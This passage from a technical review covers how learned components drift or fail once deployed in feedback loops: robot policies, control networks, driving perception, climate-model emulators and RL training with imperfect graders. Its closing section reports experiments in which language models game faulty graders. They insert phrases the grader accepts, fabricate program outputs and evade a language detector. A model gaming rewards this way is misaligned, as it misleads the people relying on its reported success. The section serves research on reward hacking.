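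Malili also made a stricter prediction, that every policy would follow the offset fully, which meant shifting by at least 80 percent of the offset and more than halfway from α to 1. Eight of the 15 policies did. Three of the other seven were feed-forward networks, which followed a real movement of the object only 60 to 81 percent of the way, about as far as they followed the false one. Their shift was smaller because they were slow to respond to any change in position, not because they were protected against bad readings. Malili did not run this comparison on the remaining four, which were diffusion policies, and they may have kept some protection.

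The diffusion policies with the lowest α, which an offline test would rate as least sensitive to bad readings, succeeded least often in use. On the can task, success rates predicted from the measured α at two new noise levels were 0.760 and 0.402, and the actual rates were 0.758 and 0.375. This does not prove that a low α causes failure, because the amount of training noise predicted success equally well. When the readings had 12 mm of fast noise, the diffusion policies trained with noise did no better than those trained without it, although noise training did help the feed-forward networks on the nut task.

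These experiments were all simulations, with two training runs (seeds) per configuration and 30 to 60 attempts per policy in the success tests. The noise was synthetic and followed a bell curve, and the policies received the object's position as numbers instead of images. A real camera's errors depend on the viewpoint and on what blocks the view, so they are less likely to be independent from one reading to the next.

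### Freezing a network after unbiased training

A network that fits its training data without bias can also fail, because using it can take the system into states outside that data. In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) calls the loss of performance after deployment the action error and distinguishes it from identification error, which arises while engineers are collecting data. An unstable machine needs a working controller during this stage. That controller reacts to random disturbances, so its commands are correlated with them, and a network trained on the data can learn the effects of the disturbances as if they were the machine's own behaviour.

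For small errors, Lippi derives a matrix version of the formula b/(1 − a) for how far a frozen network with slightly wrong parameters shifts the system's resting point. If the system started at its best operating point, the performance loss grows with the square of the shift.

The simulated test system was a single joint that becomes unstable without control. Its angle x followed

**x(t+1) = 1.05·x(t) + 0.15·x(t)³ + control + noise**

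During calibration, a basic controller moved the joint through a swing of 0.3 radians. At that angle the cubic term is 0.004, well below the noise of 0.025, so the network was very unlikely to learn it. Lippi then froze the network, added its output to the basic controller's, and commanded a much larger swing. At 1 radian, the cubic term is 0.15.

The joint's motion diverged in 64 of 100 runs. In a separate comparison, Lippi used an identification method designed to remove the bias caused by the correlated disturbances. With the network in place and frozen, the size of the joint's swing was still wrong by 48 percent, compared with an error of 2.5 percent for an adaptive controller without a neural network.

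Unbiased identification therefore did not prevent a large error in use. But the experiment both put the network into the loop and required a larger swing, which would have taken the joint into unfamiliar states regardless of the network's output. A test with the same swing before and after deployment would show how much of the error came from the network's influence on its own inputs. The results also come from only one simulated joint.

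Lippi addressed this by letting the network keep learning in use, with a limit on the size of each update. This reduced the mean squared tracking error to 0.004, compared with 0.20 for the basic controller alone and 0.12 for the frozen network in the 36 runs that did not diverge. The error depended heavily on the speed of learning, rising to 0.71 when the network learned too slowly and to 19.3 when it learned too fast and without the limit.

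### Perception errors in driving

In an automated car, a perception system reports nearby objects, a planner chooses a path, and the car's movement changes the perception system's next input. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes standard perception scores for treating all errors equally. Missing a car parked on the far side of the road can lower a score as much as missing one directly ahead. The paper proposes weighting each error by how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid a collision.

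It also points out that a test on recorded data cannot show which errors would trigger a dangerous response, while in a closed-loop test the planner can replan and sometimes compensate. This is a reason to expect detection scores to predict driving performance only weakly, but it does not measure how weakly.

Engineers can study the effect of perception errors without simulating every camera image. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes perception error models, which add an error to the true state of the surroundings. It uses three kinds of error: sudden jumps, measurement noise and a bias of limited size. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) reports that researchers have used such models to estimate how often automatic emergency braking fails. Those researchers argued that photorealistic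 simulation may be unnecessary if the model reproduces the key characteristics and probabilities of the errors.

Such a model must accurately represent how long errors last. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second, the detector misses a pedestrian in 5 percent of them, and the car can cope with any gap shorter than a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in a given run of ten images is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the misses instead come in one-second blocks, perhaps because of glare or a parked van, the chance of missing the pedestrian for a whole block is 5 percent. A score that counts missed images would be the same in both cases.

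Persistent position errors are harder for a planner to average out than brief ones. To predict how a detector will affect driving, a test on recorded data would therefore need to measure how long the detector's errors last as well as how often they occur.

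## Learned physics inside weather and climate models

Errors in a car's detector have only seconds to cause harm, but a learned component in a climate model works on the results of its own earlier outputs for years of simulated time. An error far too small to notice in one step can therefore build up.

### One step of a hybrid model

*Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a hybrid model, which combines conventional equations with a learned component. The model divides the atmosphere into 384 columns of 60 levels and advances 20 minutes at a time. In the original version, a small simulation of individual clouds in each column calculates how convection, turbulence and radiation change the air. The hybrid replaces these simulations with a neural network.

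At each step, the host system calculates how the winds move air, heat and moisture between columns. It then passes the network each column's temperature, humidity, cloud and wind, along with the incoming sunlight and the heat and moisture rising from the surface. The network returns the rates at which temperature, water vapour, cloud and wind change at each level, and the rain, snow and radiation that reach the ground. The host system multiplies the rates by 1,200 seconds, adds the results to the column and starts the next step.

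Suppose the network overestimates the heating at one level by 0.5 K per day. With 72 steps in a day, each step adds an error of about 0.007 K, but a five-year run has 131,400 steps. If nothing removed the extra heat, that level would be 15 K too warm after a month.

The extra heat normally dissipates because warm air radiates more heat and the winds carry some of the warmth away. But the extra heat is also part of the network's next input, so the network helps determine whether the error fades. If it responds to a warm column with too little cooling, more of the deviation remains after each step, which raises *a* in the simple loop equation. The warmth also alters the clouds and rain, and the column may become unlike anything in the training data.

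### Radiation emulators over months and decades

According to *Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases* (2019), the first learned parameterization to run online emulated the ECMWF's radiation scheme. Chevallier and colleagues described this emulator, NeuroFlux, in 2000. Belochitski and Krasnopolsky write that it was about ten times as fast as the original scheme in a model with 31 levels. The ECMWF used it operationally in the system that fits its forecasting model to observations. With 60 levels or more, NeuroFlux could no longer be both fast and accurate.

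The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) developed the pair of small networks that Belochitski and Krasnopolsky later tested in a newer model. The training data for the climate version came from a 17-year simulation and covered all hours of the day, all seasons and a range of greenhouse gas levels. Belochitski and Krasnopolsky, who both worked on these networks, report that the systematic errors were negligible and did not accumulate over a decade. Climate runs lasting several decades gave almost the same results with the networks as with the original scheme.

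These runs do not show that the networks were free of bias. Air that is too warm loses more heat, so the effect of a small constant bias could have levelled off early. If the networks had any bias, the runs are evidence against the stronger reading of the rule from radiation modelling, that an emulator must be free of bias to succeed.

Belochitski and Krasnopolsky took networks built in 2011 and installed them, without retraining, in the 2021 version of NCEP's forecasting model. They first had to undo some of the model's updates. The new model had 127 levels, but the networks could accept only 64. With the new cloud scheme, the networks gave physically impossible values for the infrared radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere. The networks still took the same input variables, but the new scheme raised the number of quantities the model tracks from 7 to 12. Belochitski and Krasnopolsky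 suggest that this produced combinations of input values outside the training data. They restored the old cloud scheme and, as a precaution, an older treatment of turbulence near the ground.

The hybrid model then completed two seven-month runs, one starting in January 2018 and the other in July. After the first month of each run, its global average heating rates differed from those of the control runs by 2 to 3 percent. The surface reflected almost 5 percent less sunlight, although the amount reaching it differed by only 0.2 percent.

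Some of this difference may have causes other than network error. The networks imitate the 2011 version of the radiation scheme, while the control runs used newer versions. The carbon dioxide level was 409 parts per million, compared with 350 to 380 in the training period. The runs show that the networks can keep working after substantial changes to their host system, but seven months is too short to rule out slow effects.

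### A thin layer of air at the top of the model

Bertoli, Mohebi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Machine Learning Approaches for Short‐ and Longwave Radiation Inference*, had more difficulty with the ICON model. Their networks predicted the radiation flux at each level, and ICON calculated the heating from the difference between the flux entering a layer and the flux leaving it. The same error in that difference changes the temperature much more in thin air, because there is less air to heat. An error of 0.1 W/m² changes the temperature by about 0.09 K per day in a layer that holds 100 kilograms of air per square metre, but by about 9 K per day near the top of the model, where a layer may hold only 1 kilogram.

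The most accurate design read each column level by level in both directions. Bertoli and colleagues trained it in four sizes and ran each version in ICON for three weeks, on a simulated planet covered by ocean and without seasons. The table also shows the time that each one needed for 100 model steps on 12 graphics processors:

| Radiation scheme | Adjustable numbers | Seconds per 100 steps | Average temperature above 15 km |
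|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ecRad) | – | 26 | reference |
| Large network | 17 million | 28 | close to the reference |
| Medium network | 4.4 million | 15 | fell too fast |
| Small network | 102,000 | 3 | fell too fast |
| Tiny network | 11,000 | 2 | fell too fast |

The tiny network was 13 times as fast as the original scheme and had a fairly small average error offline. When it ran inside the model, the upper atmosphere cooled at an unrealistic rate. At middle levels, the temperature fell 0.3 to 0.4 K below the reference in two weeks and then stayed there, as it would with a constant offset in a loop that damps past errors. Three weeks was not long enough to show whether the cooling higher up would also have stopped.

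Training the large network with a penalty for heating-rate errors hardly changed its offline error, but it kept temperatures near the top steady for two weeks online. Smoothing the predicted fluxes made the heating rates at the top about a hundred times as accurate offline, but online it made the temperature there rise at a constant rate from the start.

A small offset would cause a constant rise in an accumulator. The offline score was a mean absolute error, which doesn't distinguish an offset from scattered errors. Smoothing may have removed most of the scatter and left errors of one sign. Bertoli and colleagues finally stabilized the top by replacing the network's fluxes there with a simple formula.

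They also suggest that a network could predict heating rates directly, along with the fluxes at the surface and the top of the atmosphere. *Interpreting and improving the radiation parameterization for ICON with machine learning*, a doctoral thesis, takes this approach and reports that the scheme is fast and stable in a coupled model. The small networks' failure therefore does not reflect a general limit on radiation emulators.

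Weather services are now testing such networks in their operational models. *Machine learning based radiation emulation* (2026) describes one for the China Meteorological Administration that completed ten-day forecasts. In a two-month trial, its accuracy was comparable to the original scheme's and it ran about eight times as fast. An anonymous referee objected that averaging errors over the globe and over long periods can hide the regional and short-lived errors that matter most in a forecast. The referee also asked whether anyone would notice if the network made large errors near the limits of its training data without crashing the model.

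### Networks that change the clouds they see

Networks for convection and cloud formation have been harder to stabilize than radiation networks. Convection and cloud networks add and remove water, so they directly change the humidity and cloud in their next input.

*Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics* (2020) compared a neural network with a random forest, a method that averages over stored training examples. Both learned from the same global simulation with a grid of about 3 km. The neural network was more accurate offline but made the climate model unstable. A random forest can't predict anything beyond the range of its examples, which probably helped keep the climate model stable.

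*Emulating Fast Processes in Climate Models* (2022) replaced two cloud subroutines with networks that had offline skill scores of up to 99 percent. In one case, cloud built up online until the model's state was far outside the training data, and the network's accuracy fell. A recurrent network, which carries information from one level of the column to the next, was far better than a plain network offline but worse online.

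One reason for such reversals is that some inputs are useful only in stored data. *Interpretable Multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON* (2023) found that the network with the best offline score had learned a causal relation backwards. Convection produces rain, but the network used rain to infer convection, which works in stored data because the two always occur together there. In a running model, too much rain could lead the network to predict convection that isn't there. The network ran stably for the full 180 days of the test once rain and other falling water were removed from its inputs, but it was still biased, smoothing out the patterns of water vapour and average rainfall too much.

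*Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model* (2024) suggests that unrealistic cloud formation was the root cause of errors that grew online. To fix this, Lin and colleagues calculated the split between liquid and ice cloud from the temperature instead of having the network predict it. They report that this greatly reduced the online biases, and that their work produced the first stable five-year runs of this kind with a full exchange of cloud water.

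### Ninety networks with similar biases

Lin and colleagues wanted to know whether better offline predictions would improve on these results. In 2024, about 700 teams competed on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict the output of the small cloud simulations from stored inputs. Hundreds of teams scored higher than the network from the five-year runs.

Lin and colleagues then built simplified versions of networks from the five winning teams and compared them with the earlier network, a U-Net. Some of the six architectures compared neighbouring levels of a column, some passed information up and down it, and some related every level to every other one. They trained each architecture in five configurations, with three random starting points (seeds) per configuration, giving 90 networks. All the networks used the same training data and settings, including the rule for dividing cloud into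 liquid and ice.

With everything else equal, most of the winners' offline advantage over the U-Net disappeared. The 90 networks then ran in the climate model for up to five years. The table shows the results for three of the configurations:

| Architecture | Standard | Inputs scaled in three ways | Added inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | stable | all drifted badly or crashed | stable |
| Squeezeformer | stable | one of three crashed | crashed within ten days |
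| Pure ResLSTM | stable | stable | errors varied more between seeds |
| Pao Model | stable | all drifted badly or crashed | one of three finished |
| ConvNeXt | large temperature errors | all drifted badly or crashed | lowest temperature error |
| Encoder-Decoder LSTM | stable | stable | errors varied more between seeds |

The other two configurations changed the training loss. One also trained the network to predict its own error, and the other penalized errors in the differences between neighbouring levels. Most of these runs were stable, but one network crashed in the fourth year and another in the fifth. ConvNeXt, which failed in the standard configuration, ran without drift in both of these.

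The added inputs included the network's outputs from the two previous steps, the effect of the large-scale winds, and the latitude. These inputs improved the offline scores of all six architectures. Online, they moved ConvNeXt from worst to best on temperature, but they made the Squeezeformer, which had the best offline scores, crash almost immediately. A software fault ended many of these runs early, so Lin and colleagues evaluated this configuration over four years instead of five.

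Three seeds per design are enough to show that many designs can run stably, but not to measure how reliable each design is. If half of a design's runs crash, there is still a one in eight chance that all three will survive.

The biases were much more consistent than the crashes. Offline, the networks added too much moisture near the surface in the tropics and too little higher up. This error increased with the amount of rain, so it is a conditional bias, largest where convection is strongest. Online, nearly all the runs were too warm at high altitude over the poles. All the architectures had too little water vapour in the tropical atmosphere and underestimated how much its total varied.

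The offline and online patterns differed. Lin and colleagues consider the offline biases a plausible cause of the online ones, but they did not correct an offline bias to see whether the matching online bias would disappear.

### Why different networks make the same error

If six very different architectures err in the same direction, the cause is probably something they share. Lin and colleagues conclude that a more sophisticated deterministic network (one that always gives the same output for the same input) is unlikely to remove the bias.

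Missing inputs are one possible cause. The small cloud simulations carry over the positions of their clouds from the previous step, but the networks receive only averages for each column. Two columns with the same averages can therefore produce different amounts of rain, and more training data of the same kind would not help a network distinguish them. The added inputs contain some of this history. They greatly reduced the shared bias in heating and partly corrected a tendency to underestimate heavy rain.

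The loss function used in training could also bias the networks when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the same inputs lead to no rain nine times out of ten and to 10 units of rain the tenth time. Squared error is minimized by predicting the average, 1 unit. Lin and colleagues used the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly for large ones. If the switch occurs at an error of 1 unit, the best prediction p satisfies 0.9p = 0.1, so a perfectly trained network would predict about 0.11 units, a ninth of the true average.

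*Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics* proposed the same loss as a possible remedy for bias, because it keeps a few extreme rainfalls from distorting the training. Its success would depend on whether those extremes are faulty data or a real part of the average. Lin and colleagues used the Huber loss for every network, so their comparison can't show how much of the shared bias that loss caused.

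A network that predicts the average correctly would still leave out the variation around it, producing 1 unit of rain every time instead of 10 units one time in ten. In a nonlinear host model, replacing a varying quantity with its average can shift the simulated climate, just as treating uneven cloud as uniform changes how much sunlight it reflects. Lin and colleagues suggest using networks with a random element, giving them more information about cloud structure, and penalizing bias directly during training.

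All 90 networks had similar errors in how fast cloud forms and disappears, but the original entries from the top two Kaggle teams did not. Those entries did not use the researchers' rule for dividing cloud into liquid and ice. The rule improved stability but may have introduced this shared bias, although Lin and colleagues say that confirming it would take further tests.

### Ten years without a crash

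*From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* shows even more clearly that stability and bias are separate problems. The researchers trained a cloud microphysics network on 12 days of a detailed ICON simulation and ran it in a coarser version of the model. Without a rule to keep the amounts of water from becoming negative, the model crashed within days, even though the network rarely predicted negative amounts. A second rule kept the rates of change within the range seen in training. With both rules, the model could run for ten years, and they typically acted on fewer than 0.1 percent of grid points in any step.

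How long it ran also depended on the amount of training data and the size of the network. The table lists the versions in order of offline R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one that is no better than always predicting the average:

| Training samples | Adjustable numbers | Offline R² | Stable running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,000 | 0.674 | 5 days |
| 20 million | 6,700 | 0.681 | 2 months |
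| 1 million | 340,000 | 0.694 | 4 months |
| 20 million | 23,000 | 0.702 | 9 months |
| 20 million | 88,000 | 0.713 | 2 years |
| 5 million | 340,000 | 0.722 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,000 | 0.733 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 1.3 million | 0.741 | at least 10 years |
| 20 million | 340,000 | 0.742 | at least 10 years |
| 30 million | 340,000 | 0.746 | at least 10 years |

The offline scores ranked the ten versions almost exactly in order of stable running time, reversing only the 2-year and 1.3-year runs. Between the first version and the one the researchers chose, with 20 million samples and 340,000 adjustable numbers, the typical offline error fell by only about 11 percent, but the stable running time rose at least 700-fold. Nobody could have known from the offline scores alone that a score of 0.74 would be enough and 0.72 would not.

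The chosen version was stable but biased. Clouds covered 68.5 percent of the sky, compared with 63.5 percent in observations and 64.4 percent with the conventional scheme. The clouds reduced the sunlight the planet absorbs by 6.9 W/m² more than observed, while the conventional scheme's error was 0.6 W/m². These errors remained even though the researchers had tuned both versions of the model to match observations. The errors stayed roughly constant for ten years.

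The difference of 6.3 W/m² between the two schemes is about four times the shift that deliberately excessive radiation noise caused in ECHAM5 with fixed ocean temperatures. The ICON run also used fixed ocean temperatures, as did Lin and colleagues, so the loss of sunlight could not cool the sea. When Räisänen and colleagues let the ocean respond to the radiation noise, a shift that had looked negligible grew into a clear warming. The lack of drift in the ICON run therefore doesn't show that the network's bias would stay harmless if the ocean could respond.

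All the training data came from January, which may explain part of the bias. On the researchers' measure of disagreement with observations, the network and the conventional scheme both scored 0.14 in January. In July the network scored 0.47 and the conventional scheme 0.21. The researchers suspect the network learned relationships specific to January, but they have not yet trained one on July data to check.

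### What an offline score can predict

Similar problems occur outside climate modelling. In *Properties and challenges of machine learning closures for ten-moment fluid models*, Jeß, Lautenbach and colleagues (2026) studied a plasma, a gas of charged particles. A full simulation tracks how many particles move at each speed. A fluid model takes less computation because it tracks only the density, average velocity and pressure, but it needs a formula called a closure to estimate the effect of the heat flow. The researchers trained neural networks to provide the closure and tested them on Landau damping, in which a wave loses energy to particles moving at nearly the same speed as the wave.

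The smallest network had an offline R² of about 0.997, and its predictions looked identical to the correct values. Inside the fluid model, its predictions became much worse after about 12 units of time, although the training data covered 40. The best of the larger networks stayed accurate until 42.8. Jeß and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulated in the density, velocity and pressure until the network's inputs were wrong.

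The ICON microphysics network ran for ten years with an R² of 0.74, so a given score does not mean the same thing in every host system. The score depends partly on how predictable the target is, and it does not measure how much of each error the host system retains or whether the errors have the same sign.

Offline scores are more useful within one system. Jeß and colleagues trained networks of 11 sizes, with ten seeds for each size. On average, networks with lower offline errors also had lower online errors, and their results varied less between seeds, but many individual networks were exceptions. In a test with waves of different strengths, one design did worse online with strong waves, even though its offline error was lowest there. Jeß and colleagues conclude that a low offline error is necessary but not sufficient, and that only online tests can show how low it has to be.

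Offline scores are a less reliable guide when researchers change the design of a network. In *Navigating the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran 2,970 networks in a simplified climate model, 330 for each of nine designs. Two changes to the training reduced the offline error but had opposite effects online. One was removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Without dropout, the runs that finished were more accurate, but more runs crashed.

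Giving the networks their own previous outputs improved both accuracy and stability in that study. In the Kaggle follow-up, adding a set of inputs that included previous outputs made some architectures crash. A design choice that works for one kind of network may therefore fail for another, even if it improves the offline scores of both.

Online tests usually need a reference simulation, which may take too much computing to run for every case. Jeß and colleagues propose monitoring the plasma's entropy, a measure of disorder that the fluid model can calculate from its own density and pressure. In their tests, the entropy's usual pattern changed abruptly at about the time the best network's predictions began to fail. Total energy did not reveal the failure, because every hybrid simulation conserved it almost perfectly. The entropy check suits sudden failures, but a small, constant bias like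 the one in ICON's clouds might not change the pattern at all.

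## Training a model on the scores of an imperfect grader

Training a model on a grader's scores reinforces the answers that the grader overrates, so errors that are too high become more common. In a climate model, the atmosphere also reacts to an emulator's errors, but its reaction does not make errors of one sign more common.

### One round of training

For mathematics and code, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In each round, a language model writes several answers to the same problem, often 4 to 16, and the grader gives each one a score of 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and, in most versions, divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

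If the grader accepts one answer out of four, the average score is 0.25. Before the division, the accepted answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. If all four get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

A grader's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of grader errors. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4 percent and no false positives. A language-model grader had a false-negative rate of 16.2 percent and a false-positive rate of 33.6 percent.

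### Why random errors shrink the signal

Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then scores 1 − (false-negative rate) on average, and a wrong answer scores the false-positive rate. The gap between them is

**J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)**

With a perfect grader, the gap is 1. Random errors therefore multiply the average learning signal by J.

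For example, if the false-positive rate is 0.2 and the false-negative rate is 0.1, then J = 0.7. Correct answers score 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. If 40 percent of the answers are correct, the overall average is 0.48, so correct answers average 0.42 above it and wrong answers 0.28 below. With a perfect grader, they would be 0.6 above and 0.4 below. The imperfect grader shrinks both differences to 0.7 times those values but keeps their signs. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the scale slightly but not the direction.

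The grader's conditional bias against correct answers does limited harm because the algorithm compares answers only within a group, and the comparison still favours the correct ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. Let w be the share of wrong answers, η the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and σ the standard deviation of the scores. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the average change is

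**change in w per step = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²**

If J is positive, wrong answers die out however noisy the grader is, and a smaller J only slows this down. If J is zero, the average change is zero. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. The formula also gives no change when w is 1, because training can't reinforce correct answers that the model never produces.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. They randomly flipped the pass/fail results of the unit tests and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems.

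| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The results change direction near J = 0, as predicted. But the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they cannot show whether the noisier runs would eventually have caught up.

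Many training runs also include a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which acts like the fading of old deviations in the simple loop. Training settles where the learning signal balances this penalty, and a smaller J moves that point closer to the original model. Random error then lowers the final accuracy as well as the speed of learning, and longer training does not recover the lost accuracy.

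### How much random error training survives

In one of the surveyed studies, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the scores on 40 percent of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with a final score of 75.9 percent without the reversals. When 50 percent of the scores were reversed, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed, although J was 0.4 and the formula predicts slower learning in that case, not collapse.

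J describes the average update but not the noise around it. If the signal shrinks to J times its size and the noise stays about the same, training needs roughly 1/J² times as many answers to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio. That is about 6 times as many at J = 0.4 and 25 times at J = 0.2. A run can go wrong before the noise averages out, but this does not explain why Llama was so much more fragile than Qwen.

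In other studies in the survey, the harm from wrong scores depended on the setup. Reversing all the scores in up to 15 percent of groups kept the best result within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10 percent of individual scores lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In a study with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the original model, reversing scores at random lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

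Results for Qwen models on MATH-500 also need some caution. Random scores, for which J is zero, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct scores. Given the first 60 percent of each problem's text, this model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8 percent. The Qwen model had probably seen many of the problems before, so a rise in its score is weak evidence that it learned anything from the grader. Lv and colleagues used a different model from the same family.

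### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the idea that training is robust to errors. They re-examined a dataset whose answer keys earlier researchers had treated as entirely wrong, and found 16.4 percent of it unusable, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were correct. They removed these cases and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than after training on correct keys, and no better than after training that rewarded only the required answer format.

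Real mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset of questions and matching database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

A wrong answer key makes the grader reject the correct answer every time the question comes up, so the false-negative rate for that question is 1 and J is minus the false-positive rate. If half the model's wrong answers to the question match the key, J is −0.5, and training strengthens the mistake. In the mathematics dataset, the wrong keys were the base model's own mistakes. The model's average score was 149 percent higher on the wrong keys than on the correct ones because it already tended to give those answers.

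When the answer keys are random whole numbers, almost no answer matches, so J is close to zero and the formula predicts little change. But accuracy fell below the untrained model's, so this is another case where J alone did not predict the result.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different kinds of error. The studies that found training robust mostly flipped scores at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong keys that followed the model's own mistakes. Differences in training length and in the penalty for moving away from the original model explain some of the rest. Their survey does not explain why random scores helped some Qwen models. Its evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

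### Errors a model can learn to produce

Some graders consistently accept wrong answers that have a particular feature, and a model can learn to produce that feature. A model cannot make a random error more likely. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the two kinds of error. It defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and as systematic if the probability also depends on the question or on some other property of the answer.

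The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. The researchers took this perfect grader and added errors of their own. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four answers to each problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems:

| Grader during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
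|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
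| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with a certain programming term | 0.6 | 2.0 |

In most cases, random errors made accuracy rise more slowly, but it ended fairly close to the result with a perfect grader. The main exception was OLMo with half its correct answers rejected, which finished 13.5 points lower. Random false negatives also harmed OLMo more than random false positives did at the same J, the opposite of what Rad and colleagues found at J = 0.3.

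Systematic false negatives also only delayed learning, because the model could learn to avoid the rejected format. This happened even in an extreme test where the grader rejected every correct answer written in English. The false-negative rate started near 1, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to get around the language detector.

Accuracy rose and then plateaued at a lower level because the grader accepted near misses. By about step 50, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost all the answers in a group then had the same score, so the advantages were close to zero and little learning signal remained.

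The polite opening word also caused a plateau, but the programming term caused a collapse. In both cases, the model learned a style of answer and not just a word. With the opening word, it still worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With the programming term, it wrote a short program and made up the output because it couldn't run the program. The grader accepted these answers anyway, so training made them more common.

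The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. The exceptions came from a model that had already been through instruction training. It never used the programming term, so that error did no harm. But a grader that accepted near misses made the model collapse at all but the strictest tolerance, probably because the model could already get close to the right answer.

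These errors were deliberately simple, the task was simple too, and a real grader may have several interacting weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with real graders. In one case, using a language model as the grader led to collapse in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems. In another, training with incomplete program tests raised training scores by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2 points. The share of wrong programs that passed these tests did not grow over 800 steps, so a model does not always learn to exploit a systematic error.

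### Why the starting error rate is a poor guide

Egashira and colleagues then trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a grader that accepted any answer containing a particular short phrase. Before training, they measured how often each phrase occurred and calculated its conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that a perfect grader would give to answers containing the phrase. It is positive if those answers are better than the rest and negative if they are worse. Four of the phrases show how both numbers matter:

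| Share of untrained answers with the phrase | Conditional advantage | Correct answers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

At the start, the grader in the first row accepts roughly 13 percent of wrong answers, which gives a J of about 0.87. A grader that accepts half of all wrong answers at random has a J of only 0.5, yet OLMo reached 87.4 percent with the random grader and 2 percent with the first-row grader. The first-row grader always gives a score of 1 to an answer with the phrase. An answer without the phrase scores 1 only if it is correct, which at first happens about a fifth of the time, so using the phrase is a more reliable way to score well. As the model uses the phrase more often, the grader's false-positive rate rises towards 1.

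The phrase in the third row was just as bad a sign, but rarer. Answers containing it were usually wrong. Training reinforced the correct answers faster than it reinforced the phrase, and the phrase then disappeared.

The grader's error did less damage when it was less consistent. When the grader accepted answers containing the programming term only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50 percent, the models stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally.

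The symmetry of the grader's errors also mattered. A grader that accepts any answer within a certain distance of the true value lets through both overestimates and underestimates. Egashira and colleagues cut this range in half so that the grader accepted near misses on only one side. This grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

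When a perfect grader was used at one in ten training steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued still improved, but later. Preventing collapse required using it at half of the steps. In most cases the model kept the feature the faulty grader rewarded and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### How selection turns noise into bias

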